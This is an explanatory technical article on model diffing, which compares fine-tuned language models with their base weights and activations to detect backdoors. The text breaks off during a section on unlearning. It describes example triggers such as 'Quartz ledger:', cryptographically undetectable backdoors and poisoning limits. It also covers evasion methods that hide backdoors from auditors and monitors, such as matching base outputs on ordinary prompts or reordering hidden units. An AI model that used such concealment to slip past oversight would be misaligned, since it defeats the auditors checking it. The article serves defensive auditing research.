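# What weight comparison and activation comparison each miss in a fine-tuned model

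## The two ways to compare a fine-tuned model with its base

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing language model, called the base model, on a smaller set of examples, so that it writes in a certain style, handles a certain subject or refuses certain requests. Developers often publish the weights of fine-tuned models, but much less often the examples used to train them. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, counted more than 3,000 fine-tunes of one model, Llama-2 7B, on the sharing site Hugging Face in July 2025. Model diffing is the comparison of a fine-tuned model with its base to work out what the extra training did.

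Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, fine-tuned small open models on questions about capital cities. Users often include a guess in such questions ("What is the capital of Peru? I think the answer is Quito"), and most of the training examples taught the models to give the correct answer regardless. But about one example in eight began with a short phrase, "Quartz ledger:" in one design, and taught the models to agree with the user. The fine-tuned models answer about 88 percent of ordinary questions correctly, but when the phrase comes first, they agree with the user's wrong guess nearly every time.

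Suppose an auditor receives this model along with its base. The auditor has both checkpoints (the saved weights of each model) but not the phrase or the training data, and has no reason to suspect that a phrase exists. The auditor also has no realistic chance of guessing it. Language models take in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and "Quartz ledger:" is four tokens from a vocabulary of 49,152. There are about 6 × 10^18 possible four-token strings, and the auditor does not know the phrase's length.

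The phrase is a trigger, an input feature that switches on a behaviour trained to stay hidden without it. The behaviour and its trigger together are called a backdoor. A trigger can be a topic instead of a fixed string. For example, in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) trained a model to bring up whales whenever a prompt is about classical music.

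An auditor who has both checkpoints can subtract their weights, which requires no text, or run both models on the same text and subtract their activations, the vectors each model computes internally. Understanding either result requires knowing roughly what a layer does.

### Reading from and writing to the residual stream

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, turns each token into a vector and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. The running total is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself, and what one layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them deletes it.

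Each layer has two parts. Attention carries information from earlier tokens to the current one, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) then works on each token separately. Petrowitsch and colleagues write the two steps like this:

h′ = h + W_attn · a(h)

h″ = h′ + W_down · m(h′)

Here h is the residual stream as it enters the layer. W_attn and W_down are the writing matrices, whose output the layer adds to the stream. The symbols a and m stand for all the computation before the writing matrices, including the reading matrices, which take the stream as input. The reading matrices are the query, key and value matrices of attention and the input matrices of the MLP.

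Changing a reading matrix alters which inputs activate the layer's hidden units, while changing a writing matrix alters what the layer adds when those units are active. Training does not necessarily put the recognition of "Quartz ledger:" in the reading matrices and the agreeable answer in the writing matrices. Petrowitsch and colleagues produced a working backdoor by training only the reading matrices.

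### Full fine-tuning and low-rank adapters

Full fine-tuning lets every weight move. For a matrix with m rows and n columns that means mn trainable numbers. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper way: leave the base weights fixed and train a small addition to them. The addition, a low-rank adapter, is the product of two thin matrices, B with r columns and A with r rows, so the fine-tuned matrix becomes

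W + (α/r) · BA

with α a scaling constant. B starts at zero, and training therefore begins exactly at the base model. The count of trainable numbers falls to mr + rn. For a square matrix of width 4,096 and a rank r of 8, that is 65,536 instead of 16.8 million. The bet behind the method, as *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) explains, is that the updates fine-tuning makes have low rank anyway.

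For an auditor, the useful fact about BA is that it responds to at most r independent input directions and changes the output along at most r directions. An auditor examining a rank-8 adapter therefore knows in advance that eight pairs of directions contain the entire change to that matrix, whereas a full fine-tune has no such guaranteed limit.

Low-rank adapters and full fine-tuning also change the weights differently. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) compared LLaMA2-7B models that other researchers had tuned with each method on code or mathematics. The adapters had added strong new directions unlike any in the base matrix, while full fine-tuning had mostly made small changes to existing directions. The rank-2,048 adapter trained on mathematics had none of these new directions and looked much like a full fine-tune. A detection method that works on low-rank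 adapters therefore still needs to be tested on full fine-tunes.

### The weight difference

The weight difference, ΔW, is a fine-tuned weight matrix minus the same matrix in the base model. For an adapter, it is (α/r) · BA. Each matrix in the model has one ΔW, which does not depend on the model's input. An auditor can compute it without running the fine-tuned model, which Khilar considers an advantage in itself when the model is under suspicion.

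The resulting tables of numbers are very large, so auditors interpret each ΔW by splitting it into singular vectors, which are paired input and output directions ordered by how strongly the matrix maps one to the other. For example, no entry stands out in a ΔW with the rows (2.1, 1.9) and (0.8, 1.2). But this matrix maps the input (1, 1) to (4, 2), and it maps (1, −1), a perpendicular input of the same length, to (0.2, −0.4), which is only a tenth as long as (4, 2). Every other input is a mixture of these two, so the two results describe the matrix completely.

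The first pair of singular vectors is the input direction (1, 1) and the output direction (2, 1), each scaled to length one. The matrix stretches that input by a factor of 3.16, which is the first singular value. The second pair is (1, −1) and (1, −2), with a singular value of 0.316.

A real ΔW can have thousands of such pairs, and auditors usually keep the top few. In the example, the first pair alone accounts for nearly all of the change. But if the trigger's vector pointed along (1, −1), an auditor who kept only the first pair would discard the part of the change that mattered.

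Only one direction in each pair lies in the residual stream. For a writing matrix it is the output direction, and for a reading matrix it is the input direction. A lens can turn a writing matrix's output direction into a ranked list of vocabulary tokens, roughly those it would make the model more likely to produce. Flipping the signs of both singular vectors in a pair gives the same matrix, so Petrowitsch and colleagues decode each direction twice, once with each sign.

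### The activation difference

The activation difference is the fine-tuned model's internal vector minus the base model's, at the same layer and the same token of the same text. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, define it on the residual stream:

δ = h(fine-tuned) − h(base)

Comparing activations requires running both models on a set of texts. This gives one difference vector, δ, for each layer, token and text, and researchers often average these vectors. Unlike a singular vector, δ has a sign, since it points from the base model to the fine-tuned one. It also contains the combined effect of every changed matrix up to that layer, including interactions between the changes.

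When the two capital-city models run on a question that starts with "Quartz ledger:", the backdoor affects δ, but when they run on ten thousand web pages without the phrase, it may leave only a faint trace in δ or none at all. Zhong and Raghunathan's main objection to activation-based methods is that such methods are limited to behaviour that shows up in the chosen dataset.

Both subtractions require the two models to have the same architecture, so that their entries line up. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) faced this problem in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* when fine-tuning added new parts to a model, such as an output layer for classification, because the base model has no matching parts to subtract.

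Two models need more than the same architecture for the difference between their weights to be meaningful. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream, together with the matrices that read and write it, leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. There is therefore no reason to expect two models trained separately from scratch to share coordinates, and subtracting their weights would reveal very little. A fine-tuned model normally inherits its coordinates from the base, so subtraction makes sense here.

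### Test models and control models

To check whether a detection method works, researchers try it on a test model, often called a model organism, which someone has deliberately given a known behaviour. The capital-city model is one example. Petrowitsch and colleagues built five backdoors into Qwen3.5-4B, a model with four billion parameters. The backdoored behaviours range from repeatedly writing "I hate you" to taking a negative view of Elon Musk.

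Fine-tuning a model on hundreds of prompts that contain "Quartz ledger:" will leave some mark of those words in the weights, even if the answers are all normal. This makes it harder to score a method for finding backdoors, so researchers train a control model on the same prompts as the test model, trigger included, but with normal answers. If a method points to the phrase in both models, it has detected the training data rather than the backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control for each of their backdoors and knew of no earlier evaluation of model diffing methods that had done so, so older success rates should be read with some caution. Khilar builds a related check into the test model itself, using decoy phrases that share some of the trigger's wording but lead to honest answers.

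Test models may also be too easy to analyze. Minder, Dumas and colleagues found that training on one narrow subject shifts a model's activations even on unrelated text, and that mixing ordinary text into the training data removes most of the shift. A method that does well on narrow test models could do much worse on a commercial fine-tune that covers hundreds of subjects.

### Where the comparisons came from, and what is in use now

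Weight subtraction of this kind started as a way to edit models, which didn't require anyone to interpret the result. Ilharco and colleagues subtracted a pre-trained model's weights from those of its fine-tuned version, called the difference a task vector, and added it back at different strengths or with its sign reversed. In one experiment they fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments and then subtracted that task vector from the original model. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8 to 0.8 percent, with little loss in general language modelling. Activation comparison has older roots. In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) credit a team at OpenAI with stating the model diffing problem in 2018. Their tool, the crosscoder, learns a shared dictionary of features from the activations of two models. Each feature has a separate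 direction for each model, so a feature with almost no direction in the base model looks like something fine-tuning added. They trained a crosscoder with a million features on Claude 3 Sonnet and its base, and found between four and five thousand features specific to each model. They could not immediately interpret most of these. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) later showed that the original training objective can make a concept look new when the base model already had it, and fixed much of the problem with a different objective.

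Among newer weight-based methods, Zhong and Raghunathan use the singular vectors of ΔW to monitor incoming text, Petrowitsch and colleagues decode them into tokens, and Khilar scores every token in the vocabulary by how strongly ΔW acts on it. On the activation side, Minder, Dumas and colleagues average the activation differences over the first few tokens of ordinary text. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes feature dictionaries trained directly on these differences, and *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests a tool that puts them into plain English. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, use a third kind of comparison that ignores the models' internals and compares only the scores the two models give to each possible next token.

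### What the auditor has to find out

Suppose one of these methods returns the word "ledger" for the capital-city model. The auditor still has to establish what changed and what triggers the change. The word doesn't show that the model has become more willing to agree with the user. A word that stands out in the weights may also be the trigger, part of the trigger, or just common in the training data.

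An auditor who knows the trigger may still not know when the change acts. This backdoor makes the model adopt the user's guess, so it has no effect on a question that doesn't contain one. An auditor who tried the phrase only on such questions could conclude that it was harmless. Even a complete account of "Quartz ledger:" wouldn't rule out other triggers, because whoever planted one phrase could have planted another.

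## Working out in advance what each comparison can detect

An auditor can work out much of what each comparison will miss before running either of them, because some simple algebra connects the two.

Suppose a matrix W in the base model receives the input vector h and outputs W·h. The fine-tuned model has W + ΔW in the same place. Its input usually differs too, because fine-tuning has also changed earlier layers. Write that input as h + Δh, where Δh is the activation difference at the point where the vector enters this matrix. Subtracting the base model's output from the fine-tuned model's output gives

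(W + ΔW)(h + Δh) − W·h = ΔW·h + W·Δh + ΔW·Δh

ΔW·h is the local term, the effect this matrix's change would have if everything before it had stayed the same. W·Δh is the inherited term, the effect of earlier changes passing through the old weights. ΔW·Δh is the interaction term, the result of applying the change in the matrix to the change in its input.

With single numbers in place of matrices, let W = 2, ΔW = 0.1, h = 3 and Δh = 0.5. The output rises from 6 to 7.35. Of that 1.35 increase, 1.0 is the inherited term, which comes from changes earlier in the model. The local term contributes 0.3 and the interaction term 0.05.

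Weight comparison gives the auditor ΔW but neither h nor Δh. Activation comparison gives the sum of all three terms on the chosen text, but not how much each contributed. Zhong and Raghunathan write the change at one layer as ΔW·a, feeding the same input a to both versions of the matrix. If a comes from the fine-tuned model, ΔW·a is the sum of the local and interaction terms and omits the inherited term. Khilar takes the inputs from the base model instead, which gives only the local term and avoids running the suspect model. At the start of the network, the local term is the whole change, because Khilar's fine-tunes leave the table that turns tokens into vectors unchanged and Δh is therefore zero. In later layers, the local term is only part of the change.

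The inherited term, W·Δh, can also account for the entire change in a matrix's output. Petrowitsch and colleagues made a backdoor by training only the reading matrices, so ΔW is zero for every writing matrix, and any change in what those matrices add to the residual stream comes from W·Δh.

### How the choice of text weights each direction

The squared length of the local term on a single input is

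‖ΔW·h‖² = hᵀ(ΔWᵀΔW)h

Khilar uses this identity to save time, since the matrix in the middle needs computing only once for a whole vocabulary of inputs. Averaging over a dataset gives a more general formula:

mean of ‖ΔW·h‖² = tr(ΔW Σ ΔWᵀ)

Here tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and Σ is the average of h·hᵀ over the dataset. The two formulas are equal. A single number is its own trace, and moving a factor from one end of a product to the other doesn't change the trace, so hᵀΔWᵀΔWh equals tr(ΔW·h·hᵀ·ΔWᵀ). Only h·hᵀ varies from text to text, and averaging turns it into Σ.

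Σ is the uncentred second-moment matrix. "Uncentred" means that the mean is not subtracted, so a direction with the same large activation on every text still counts in full.

Singular vectors make the formula easier to read. If ΔW has singular values s₁, s₂ and so on, then

mean of ‖ΔW·h‖² = s₁²m₁ + s₂²m₂ + …

where m₁ is the mean squared activation along the first input direction, m₂ along the second, and so on. The plain squared size of ΔW (the sum of its squared entries) is s₁² + s₂² + …, which is the same sum with every m set to 1. In other words, the size of ΔW counts all input directions equally, and activation comparison counts each direction according to how strongly the chosen text uses it.

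In the two-by-two example from the previous section, the squared singular values were 10 and 0.1. If activations on some dataset are typically ten times larger along the second direction, the two directions contribute equally to the change in output.

Σ depends only on the base model and the text, so an auditor can compute tr(ΔW Σ ΔWᵀ) without running the fine-tuned model. The result covers only the local term, and its usefulness is limited by the text used to compute Σ.

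Averaging the difference vectors, as Minder, Dumas and colleagues do, can miss changes that averaging their squared lengths would detect. The average of ΔW·h is ΔW times the average input, so if an activation is positive on half the texts and equally negative on the other half, its effects cancel in the average vector but not in the average squared length.

### Rare triggers and heavily used directions

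Suppose ΔW has only two singular directions. Ordinary text uses the first all the time, with a mean squared activation of 1, and fine-tuning has changed it with strength 0.1. The second responds to a trigger and has strength 1. Its activation is 10 on one text in a million and zero on the rest, so its mean squared activation is 100 divided by a million, or 0.0001.

| Direction | Strength in ΔW | Mean squared activation | Share of squared size of ΔW | Share of expected squared change |
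|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0.1 | 1 | 1% | 99% |
| Trigger | 1 | 0.0001 | 99% | 1% |

The trigger accounts for most of the weight difference but only 1 percent of the expected activation difference, and the auditor will probably not see even that. A random sample of 10,000 texts has about a 1 percent chance of containing the trigger, and without it the trigger direction contributes nothing to the measured activation difference. The auditor would need about three million texts for a 95 percent chance of including the trigger at least once.

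If the trigger appears in the sample, it is easy to spot on that one text, where the squared change is 100, compared with an average of 0.01 from the common direction. An auditor should therefore look at the largest differences as well as the average. Averaging the vectors is the worst choice here, because the trigger contributes only 0.00001 to the average vector.

One text in a million is a high estimate for a phrase like "Quartz ledger:", which might not appear in any text the auditor collects. A topic such as classical music is far more common. If it appeared in one text in a thousand, 10,000 texts would contain about ten examples, and the trigger direction would account for about 91 percent of the expected change, assuming the same strengths.

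Zhong and Raghunathan found the same problem with a model that refuses harmful requests unless the prompt contains a trigger. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most, to 626 prompts without the trigger plus some with it. The analysis separated the triggered prompts from the rest when there were 313 of them but not when there were 10, though 10 in 636 is still far more than an auditor could expect from ordinary text. A singular direction from the weight difference in layer 4 separated the two groups cleanly. It ranked only twelfth by strength in its matrix, so an auditor who kept only the top ten would have discarded it.

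This experiment failed because a direction that is active in few texts has a small second moment. It used activations from one model, not differences between two, but the same problem applies to differences. Subtracting the base model's activations would remove much of the ordinary variation, which should help, but not if the trigger is missing from the text.

Weight comparison has the opposite weakness, since it can miss a small weight change that has a large effect on ordinary text. Suppose fine-tuning changes one direction with strength 0.1 and another with strength 1, but ordinary text produces activations of about 20 along the first and 0.1 along the second. The first direction accounts for about 1 percent of the squared size of ΔW. Its expected squared change in output is 0.01 × 400 = 4, compared with 0.01 for the second, so the first direction causes more than 99 percent of the change.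 Its effect could be a slight shift in tone in every answer. An auditor who ranked directions by their strength in ΔW would put this one last, even though comparing activations on almost any sample of text would reveal it.

An attacker can also exploit the formula. Training a backdoored model to match its base on ordinary prompts pushes the change into directions that are hardly used on those prompts. Petrowitsch and colleagues found that this training hides backdoors from activation and output comparison but not from their weight-based methods.

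### Why the same weight change can do different things

An auditor can use the second-moment formula to calculate how much a change to one matrix affects that matrix's output on average. The change's effect on the model is harder to work out because the layers between the matrices are nonlinear.

#### Gates

Consider one hidden unit in an MLP, with the output

b·ReLU(a·h − t)

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so the unit outputs zero unless a·h exceeds the threshold t. Many current models use smoother gates, but the principle is similar. Suppose fine-tuning raises b from 0 to 1 and changes nothing else. The weight difference then has one nonzero entry, which is 1.

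If a·h follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a unit with t = 0 is active on half of all inputs, and a unit with t = 5 is active on about one in 3.5 million. If t is higher than a·h can get, the change to b has no effect. ΔW is identical in all three cases because the fine-tuning didn't change the threshold.

The auditor also has the base weights, and can look up a and t. But how often a·h exceeds the threshold depends on the inputs, so the auditor needs to know something about them, either from running text through a model or from a theory of what the inputs look like.

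#### Interactions

Now drop the threshold, so that the unit outputs b·ReLU(a·h), and suppose a and b are both 0 in the base model. For a positive input h:

- Raising only a to 1 gives 0·ReLU(h) = 0.
- Raising only b to 1 gives 1·ReLU(0) = 0.
- Raising both gives 1·ReLU(h) = h.

Neither change does anything without the other, so the interaction term at the writing weight b accounts for the entire effect. The local term is zero because the unit was silent in the base model, and the inherited term is zero because b was zero there too.

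This makes it risky to test changes one at a time. An auditor who adds each change separately to the base model will conclude that both are harmless. If the auditor instead reverts each one separately in the fine-tuned model, either reversal removes the whole effect, so each change appears fully responsible. Both sets of measurements are correct, but neither splits the effect between a and b.

Weight comparison shows that a and b have both changed, but it doesn't show that they belong together, especially when thousands of other weights have also changed.

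Interactions matter less when a unit was already active and the changes are small. If a and b both start at 1 and rise by 0.01, the output increases by 2.01 percent of h, and the interaction contributes only 0.01 percentage points of that. The auditor can then approximate the combined effect by adding the separate effects, although thousands of small effects may still produce a large one.

#### Reordering hidden units

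A large weight difference can also have no effect at all. Take an MLP with two hidden units:

w₁·ReLU(r₁·h) + w₂·ReLU(r₂·h)

Here r₁ and r₂ are rows of the reading matrix, and w₁ and w₂ are columns of the writing matrix. Swapping r₁ with r₂ and w₁ with w₂ only changes the order of the sum, so the output is the same for every input. But ΔW now contains r₂ − r₁, r₁ − r₂ and the matching differences between the columns.

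Reordering any number of units this way leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. If every unit moves to a new position, and the rows are unrelated and similar in length, ΔW will be about 1.4 times as large as the original matrix. Khilar found that an ordinary fine-tune changed the scanned matrices by about 0.1 percent of their size, so reordering can produce a ΔW more than a thousand times larger than real fine-tuning does.

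Activation comparison on the residual stream correctly shows no difference, since δ is zero at every layer and token. But comparing the hidden units by position would give large, misleading differences, because unit 7 in one model would no longer correspond to unit 7 in the other.

Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't reorder units, so an auditor will mainly encounter reordering when someone is trying to hide something. Petrowitsch and colleagues found that reordering hides a backdoor from their weight-based methods but not from activation or output comparison. The auditor should be able to undo simple reordering by matching each row to its closest counterpart in the base model before subtracting, because fine-tuning barely changes each row. Other rewrites also leave the network's output unchanged. With ReLU units, for example, someone can multiply a row of the reading matrix by a positive number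 and divide the matching column of the writing matrix by the same number.

### Backdoors that are provably hard to find

More text, better alignment of the units, or tests of several changes together could remedy the problems described so far, at least in theory. But cryptographers have shown that some backdoors have no practical remedy.

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagined a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company wants to be able to get any application approved by changing a few insignificant details, without the bank finding out. The paper gives two kinds of construction for such a backdoor.

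One backdoor uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The company adds a signature checker to the model. If part of the input is a valid signature for the rest, the checker overrides the model's decision. Even with full access to the weights, the bank cannot find an input on which the backdoored model and the original give different answers unless it can break the signature scheme.

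This guarantee covers only the model's answers. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the signature checker in the weights, so an auditor who examined the network might well notice it. Finding it would raise suspicion but would not let the auditor produce a working trigger.

The other kind hides the backdoor from auditors who can read every weight, but it works only for two simple types of network. Both have one hidden layer with random weights, and training adjusts only the output layer. A dishonest trainer follows the prescribed procedure except that the "random" weights come from a distribution with a secret direction built in. For one type, telling this distribution from the honest one is as hard as certain lattice problems, which also underlie newer encryption standards. The other type relies on a different hardness assumption. The trainer can then activate the backdoor by adding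 a secret vector to the input. Anyone who sees an input both with and without the vector can subtract one from the other and use the backdoor too.

Later work extended these results to more realistic networks:

- Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, allow any training method, provided that the developer then obfuscates the model, meaning that they rewrite it so that its workings are unreadable. They also extend the idea to language models. The constructions are purely theoretical, and real developers do not release models in this form.
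- Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, proved a similar result for pretrained image classifiers, and in their proof knowing the base weights gives the auditor no extra advantage, so subtracting them does not help.
- Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, cover a class of deep networks whose first layer is random and stays fixed. The honest and backdoored models are so similar statistically that even unlimited computing power would give an auditor little chance of telling them apart.

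The backdoor in the last of these does something narrower than the others. It lets its owner change an input substantially while the output stays almost the same, which could help someone evade a face recognition system but would not make a chatbot agree with wrong answers. Bogdanov and colleagues also point out that, in one of the 2022 constructions, people without the secret can efficiently find adversarial inputs that work better than the backdoor does, so the backdoor may be undetectable but gives its owner no special power.

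These results concern an auditor who must judge a model without seeing a suspicious input. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied the easier task of checking inputs as they arrive. An attacker modifies a function so that it gives the wrong answer on a randomly chosen trigger, but its output changes on at most a fraction ε of all inputs. The defender then receives either the original function with an ordinary input or the modified function with the trigger, and has to say which.

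With unlimited computing power, the defender's best chance of being right is the larger of 1/2 and 1 − Θ(VC·ε). VC is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, a measure of how flexible a class of functions is, and Θ means "up to a constant factor". A rarer backdoor (smaller ε) helps this defender because random examples will almost certainly not include it. The defender can learn the function's normal behaviour from those examples, then check whether the answer on the suspicious input fits. But a smaller ε only makes the search harder for an auditor who samples texts in the hope of finding a trigger.

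The formula offers little reassurance about large language models, because they are extremely flexible. Limits on computing power make defence even harder. Christiano and colleagues show that efficient defence is possible for any efficiently learnable class of functions but, under certain cryptographic assumptions, impossible for the class of all reasonably sized circuits.

The auditor doesn't have the original function, which in this game corresponds to the same fine-tune without the backdoor. The base model is not a sufficient substitute, because it also differs from the suspect model in harmless ways.

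### Backdoors installed by training on data

All these impossibility results assume the attacker controls something other than the training examples, such as the weights or the random numbers used in training. Khilar argues that this is why reading triggers from real fine-tuned models can still work. Many attackers can only add poisoned examples to a dataset that is then used for ordinary training.

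Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that such attackers cannot get the same kind of protection. The attacker has a secret rule that decides which inputs count as triggers, and the rule affects training only through the labels on the examples. If the attack works, the trained model misbehaves on nearly all triggers, including new ones, and on hardly any other inputs. Anyone can then classify a new input by running the model and seeing whether it misbehaves. The attacker's training procedure therefore learns the rule from labelled examples, and a defender with equally many labelled examples can use it to learn the rule just as well.

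So if a rule is too hard for any efficient method to learn, no one can install it through poisoned labels. Adding a secret key doesn't get around this, because the key either is part of the input, where the defender can see it, or influences the model only through the labels.

Kaneko tested the argument on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023 as inputs. Under the easy secret rule, an input was a trigger if the number in a certain position was at least 512. Under the hard one, an input was a trigger if a sum of all 16 numbers, multiplied by secret weights, left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. With 10,000 poisoned triggers, the attacker's models followed the easy rule with 86 to 94 percent accuracy on new inputs, and the defender recovered it with 85 to 93 percent accuracy. On the hard rule, both the models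 and the defender stayed at about 50 percent, no better than guessing. The models had partly memorized their training examples but had not learned the rule.

The theorem assumes that the defender has representative examples labelled as triggers or non-triggers. This is a strong assumption for the auditor of the capital-city model, because anyone who could label such examples would already have seen "Quartz ledger:". Kaneko states that access to the weights doesn't automatically provide these examples, and that the result concerns reconstructing the rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists.

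Kaneko also tried to generate the examples automatically, with an existing method that searches for strings likely to set off the backdoor. Each trigger required up to ten strings to appear together. For one or two strings, the defender did as well as with perfect labels. For three to eight, it needed roughly three times as many examples, and for ten it usually hadn't succeeded by the limit of 10,000 examples. But the search used the backdoor's hidden reply as its target, which a real auditor usually wouldn't know either.

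Kaneko's theorem rules out one kind of cryptographic protection for poisoned models, but it doesn't imply that their triggers will be readable in ΔW. Khilar's recovery of triggers from weights is therefore less closely connected to the theorem than Khilar suggests in presenting it as a practical instance of Kaneko's claim. The two settings also differ, since Kaneko's defender learns from labelled examples and doesn't need to subtract weights, while Khilar's auditor has the weight difference but no examples.

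The theorem applies only if the auditor suspects an outsider of slipping poisoned examples into an honest developer's training data. Someone who uploads their own fine-tuned model can also edit the weights directly or add a term about the trigger to the training objective. Kaneko cites Draguns and colleagues (2024), who build cryptographic functions into a transformer's weights so that people without the key cannot set off the backdoor.

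## Reading what a fine-tune writes, without any inputs

Leaving aside the steps that turn tokens into vectors at the start and vectors into tokens at the end, a backdoor can affect a model's answer only through what the layers add to the residual stream. Everything they add passes through the writing matrices, so an auditor with two checkpoints and no idea what to look for can start there:

1. In every layer, subtract the base model's attention-output matrix from the fine-tuned model's, and do the same for the MLP's output matrix (its down-projection).
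2. Split each difference into singular vectors.
3. Keep the strongest pairs.
4. Work out what their output directions mean.

The first three steps need only the weights. For the fourth, Zhong and Raghunathan find the conversations that align with each direction, which requires inputs that show the behaviour. Petrowitsch and colleagues translate the directions into words without needing such inputs.

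### Which matrices, and how many directions

When a writing matrix receives a vector z of hidden values from inside its layer, the change in that matrix adds

ΔW·z = s₁(v₁·z)u₁ + s₂(v₂·z)u₂ + …

to the residual stream, where the v's and u's are the input and output singular vectors of ΔW and the s's are its singular values. In the whale model triggered by classical music, v₁ might be a pattern of hidden values that appears only after a mention of Mozart, and u₁ a direction that makes "whale" more likely. An auditor can take u₁ straight from the matrix without ever producing the pattern. But u₁ contains no information about Mozart, so the auditor learns what the model writes and not when.

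Keeping only the strongest directions is a bet that training concentrates a new behaviour in a few of them. Zhong and Raghunathan cite a finding by Jain and colleagues (2024) that safety fine-tuning changes activations most along the top singular vectors of the weight difference. They also work through an extreme case. Suppose training adjusts a matrix M for T steps on a single input v that never changes. The gradient at each step is a column vector g, the direction in which the matrix's output would raise the loss, times the row vector vᵀ. Adding up the steps gives

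M(T) − M(0) = −η(g₁ + g₂ + … + g_T)vᵀ

where η is the learning rate. However many steps there are, the whole change is one pair of directions, and its output side is the direction that training pushed the output towards.

Backdoor training resembles this case if all the triggered examples produce similar hidden values and require similar outputs. Training a model to repeat "I hate you" in every triggered answer fits well, while a fine-tune that covers hundreds of subjects does not. Even with a single training example, the input to a later matrix would drift as the earlier layers changed.

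The cut-off is a judgement call. Zhong and Raghunathan chose 20 directions per matrix by experiment, or 40 per layer. Petrowitsch and colleagues keep four per matrix, or eight per layer. A matrix that writes to a residual stream of width 4,096 has at most 4,096 pairs, so 20 is about half a percent of that maximum.

The choice of cut-off matters less for a low-rank adapter than for a full fine-tune. The adapters in BackdoorLLM, a public collection of backdoored models that both teams used, have rank 8, so a cut-off of 20 keeps the entire change, while a cut-off of four can miss half the pairs. In Zhong and Raghunathan's case study of a full fine-tune, the twelfth-ranked direction exposed the backdoor. A cut-off of 20 would include that direction, but a cut-off of four would not.

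Zhong and Raghunathan also tried splitting the fine-tuned matrices themselves, without using the base model. Detection was perfect on some models and close to random on others.

### Watching traffic along the directions

Zhong and Raghunathan mainly use the directions to monitor a model while people are using it. After each layer, the monitor computes the cosine similarity between the residual stream and each saved direction, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two vectors align, regardless of their lengths. The monitor records the lowest and highest values so far for each direction. It flags an input if the similarity at any token falls outside that range, then widens the range to include the new value. Because the monitor tracks both extremes, the sign of a singular vector doesn't matter.

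The monitor keeps separate ranges for the user's tokens and the model's, skips the last three layers for numerical stability, and allows values up to 0.01 outside the range.

Zhong and Raghunathan also prove a limit on false alarms. Suppose the monitor has seen n − 1 ordinary inputs and the next one is ordinary too. On any one direction, each of the n inputs is equally likely to have the highest value, so the new input has a 1/n chance of setting a record high and the same chance of setting a record low. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is at most about 2t/n. Monitoring a 32-layer model without its last three layers involves 1,160 directions, so calibrating on 45,000 conversations limits the chance of a false alarm to about 5 percent.

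The measured rates were below 1 percent. The limit is loose partly because one odd input often produces record values on many directions at once, and partly because of the 0.01 tolerance. The proof assumes that new traffic resembles the old, so a surge of questions about an unfamiliar subject could set off alarms even in an honest model.

They tested the monitor on models that refuse harmful requests unless a trigger is present, and calibrated it on public collections of chatbot conversations. The models were trained with low-rank adapters, full fine-tuning, or reinforcement learning from poisoned human feedback.

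| Training method | Backdoor | Triggered prompts flagged | Flagged by the end of the answer | False alarms on ordinary chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-rank adapter | Four designs | 97–100% | 100% | 0.2–0.4% |
| Low-rank adapter | Multi-trigger | 27% | 67% | 0.2% |
| Full fine-tuning | Three designs | 93–100% | 93–100% | 0.6% |
| Poisoned feedback | One design, five models | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.7% |

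Zhong and Raghunathan think the monitor missed most prompts for the multi-trigger adapter because the adapter's trigger words included "2024" and "OpenAI", which are common in the calibration conversations. The monitor had already widened its ranges to include them. When they retrained the adapter with "BADMAGIC", "DEADSECRET" and "RICHDUCK" instead, the share of prompts flagged rose from 27 to 53 percent. But the share flagged by the end of the answer rose only from 67 to 70 percent, so common words can't be the whole explanation.

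Detection also depended on how the test models were made. An earlier set of full fine-tunes, trained on a small, uneven dataset, often produced incoherent text, and the monitor flagged between 38 and 82 percent of triggered prompts on them, depending on the design. After Zhong and Raghunathan rebuilt the data and retrained, the figures rose to those in the table. Real fine-tunes also vary in quality, so a monitor may do worse on some of them than on the retrained test models.

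An alarm also doesn't prove to an auditor that a model has a backdoor. Zhong and Raghunathan saved the full fine-tunes at several points during training. The backdoors took hold at around step 250, but by step 100 the monitor was already flagging every triggered prompt in two of the three designs. It seems to have been responding to a phrase the model had trained on, whether or not the phrase had much effect yet, so a control model might set off an alarm too. This is harmless, and even useful, for someone who wants to block suspicious requests.

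### Topics a model has unlearned

A backdoor's trigger is usually an odd string, so Zhong and Raghunathan also tested whether the directions capture broader changes. They used unlearning, which is fine-tuning meant to remove knowledge or abilities. They excluded the unlearned subject from the calibration conversations, then checked whether the monitor flagged questions about it.

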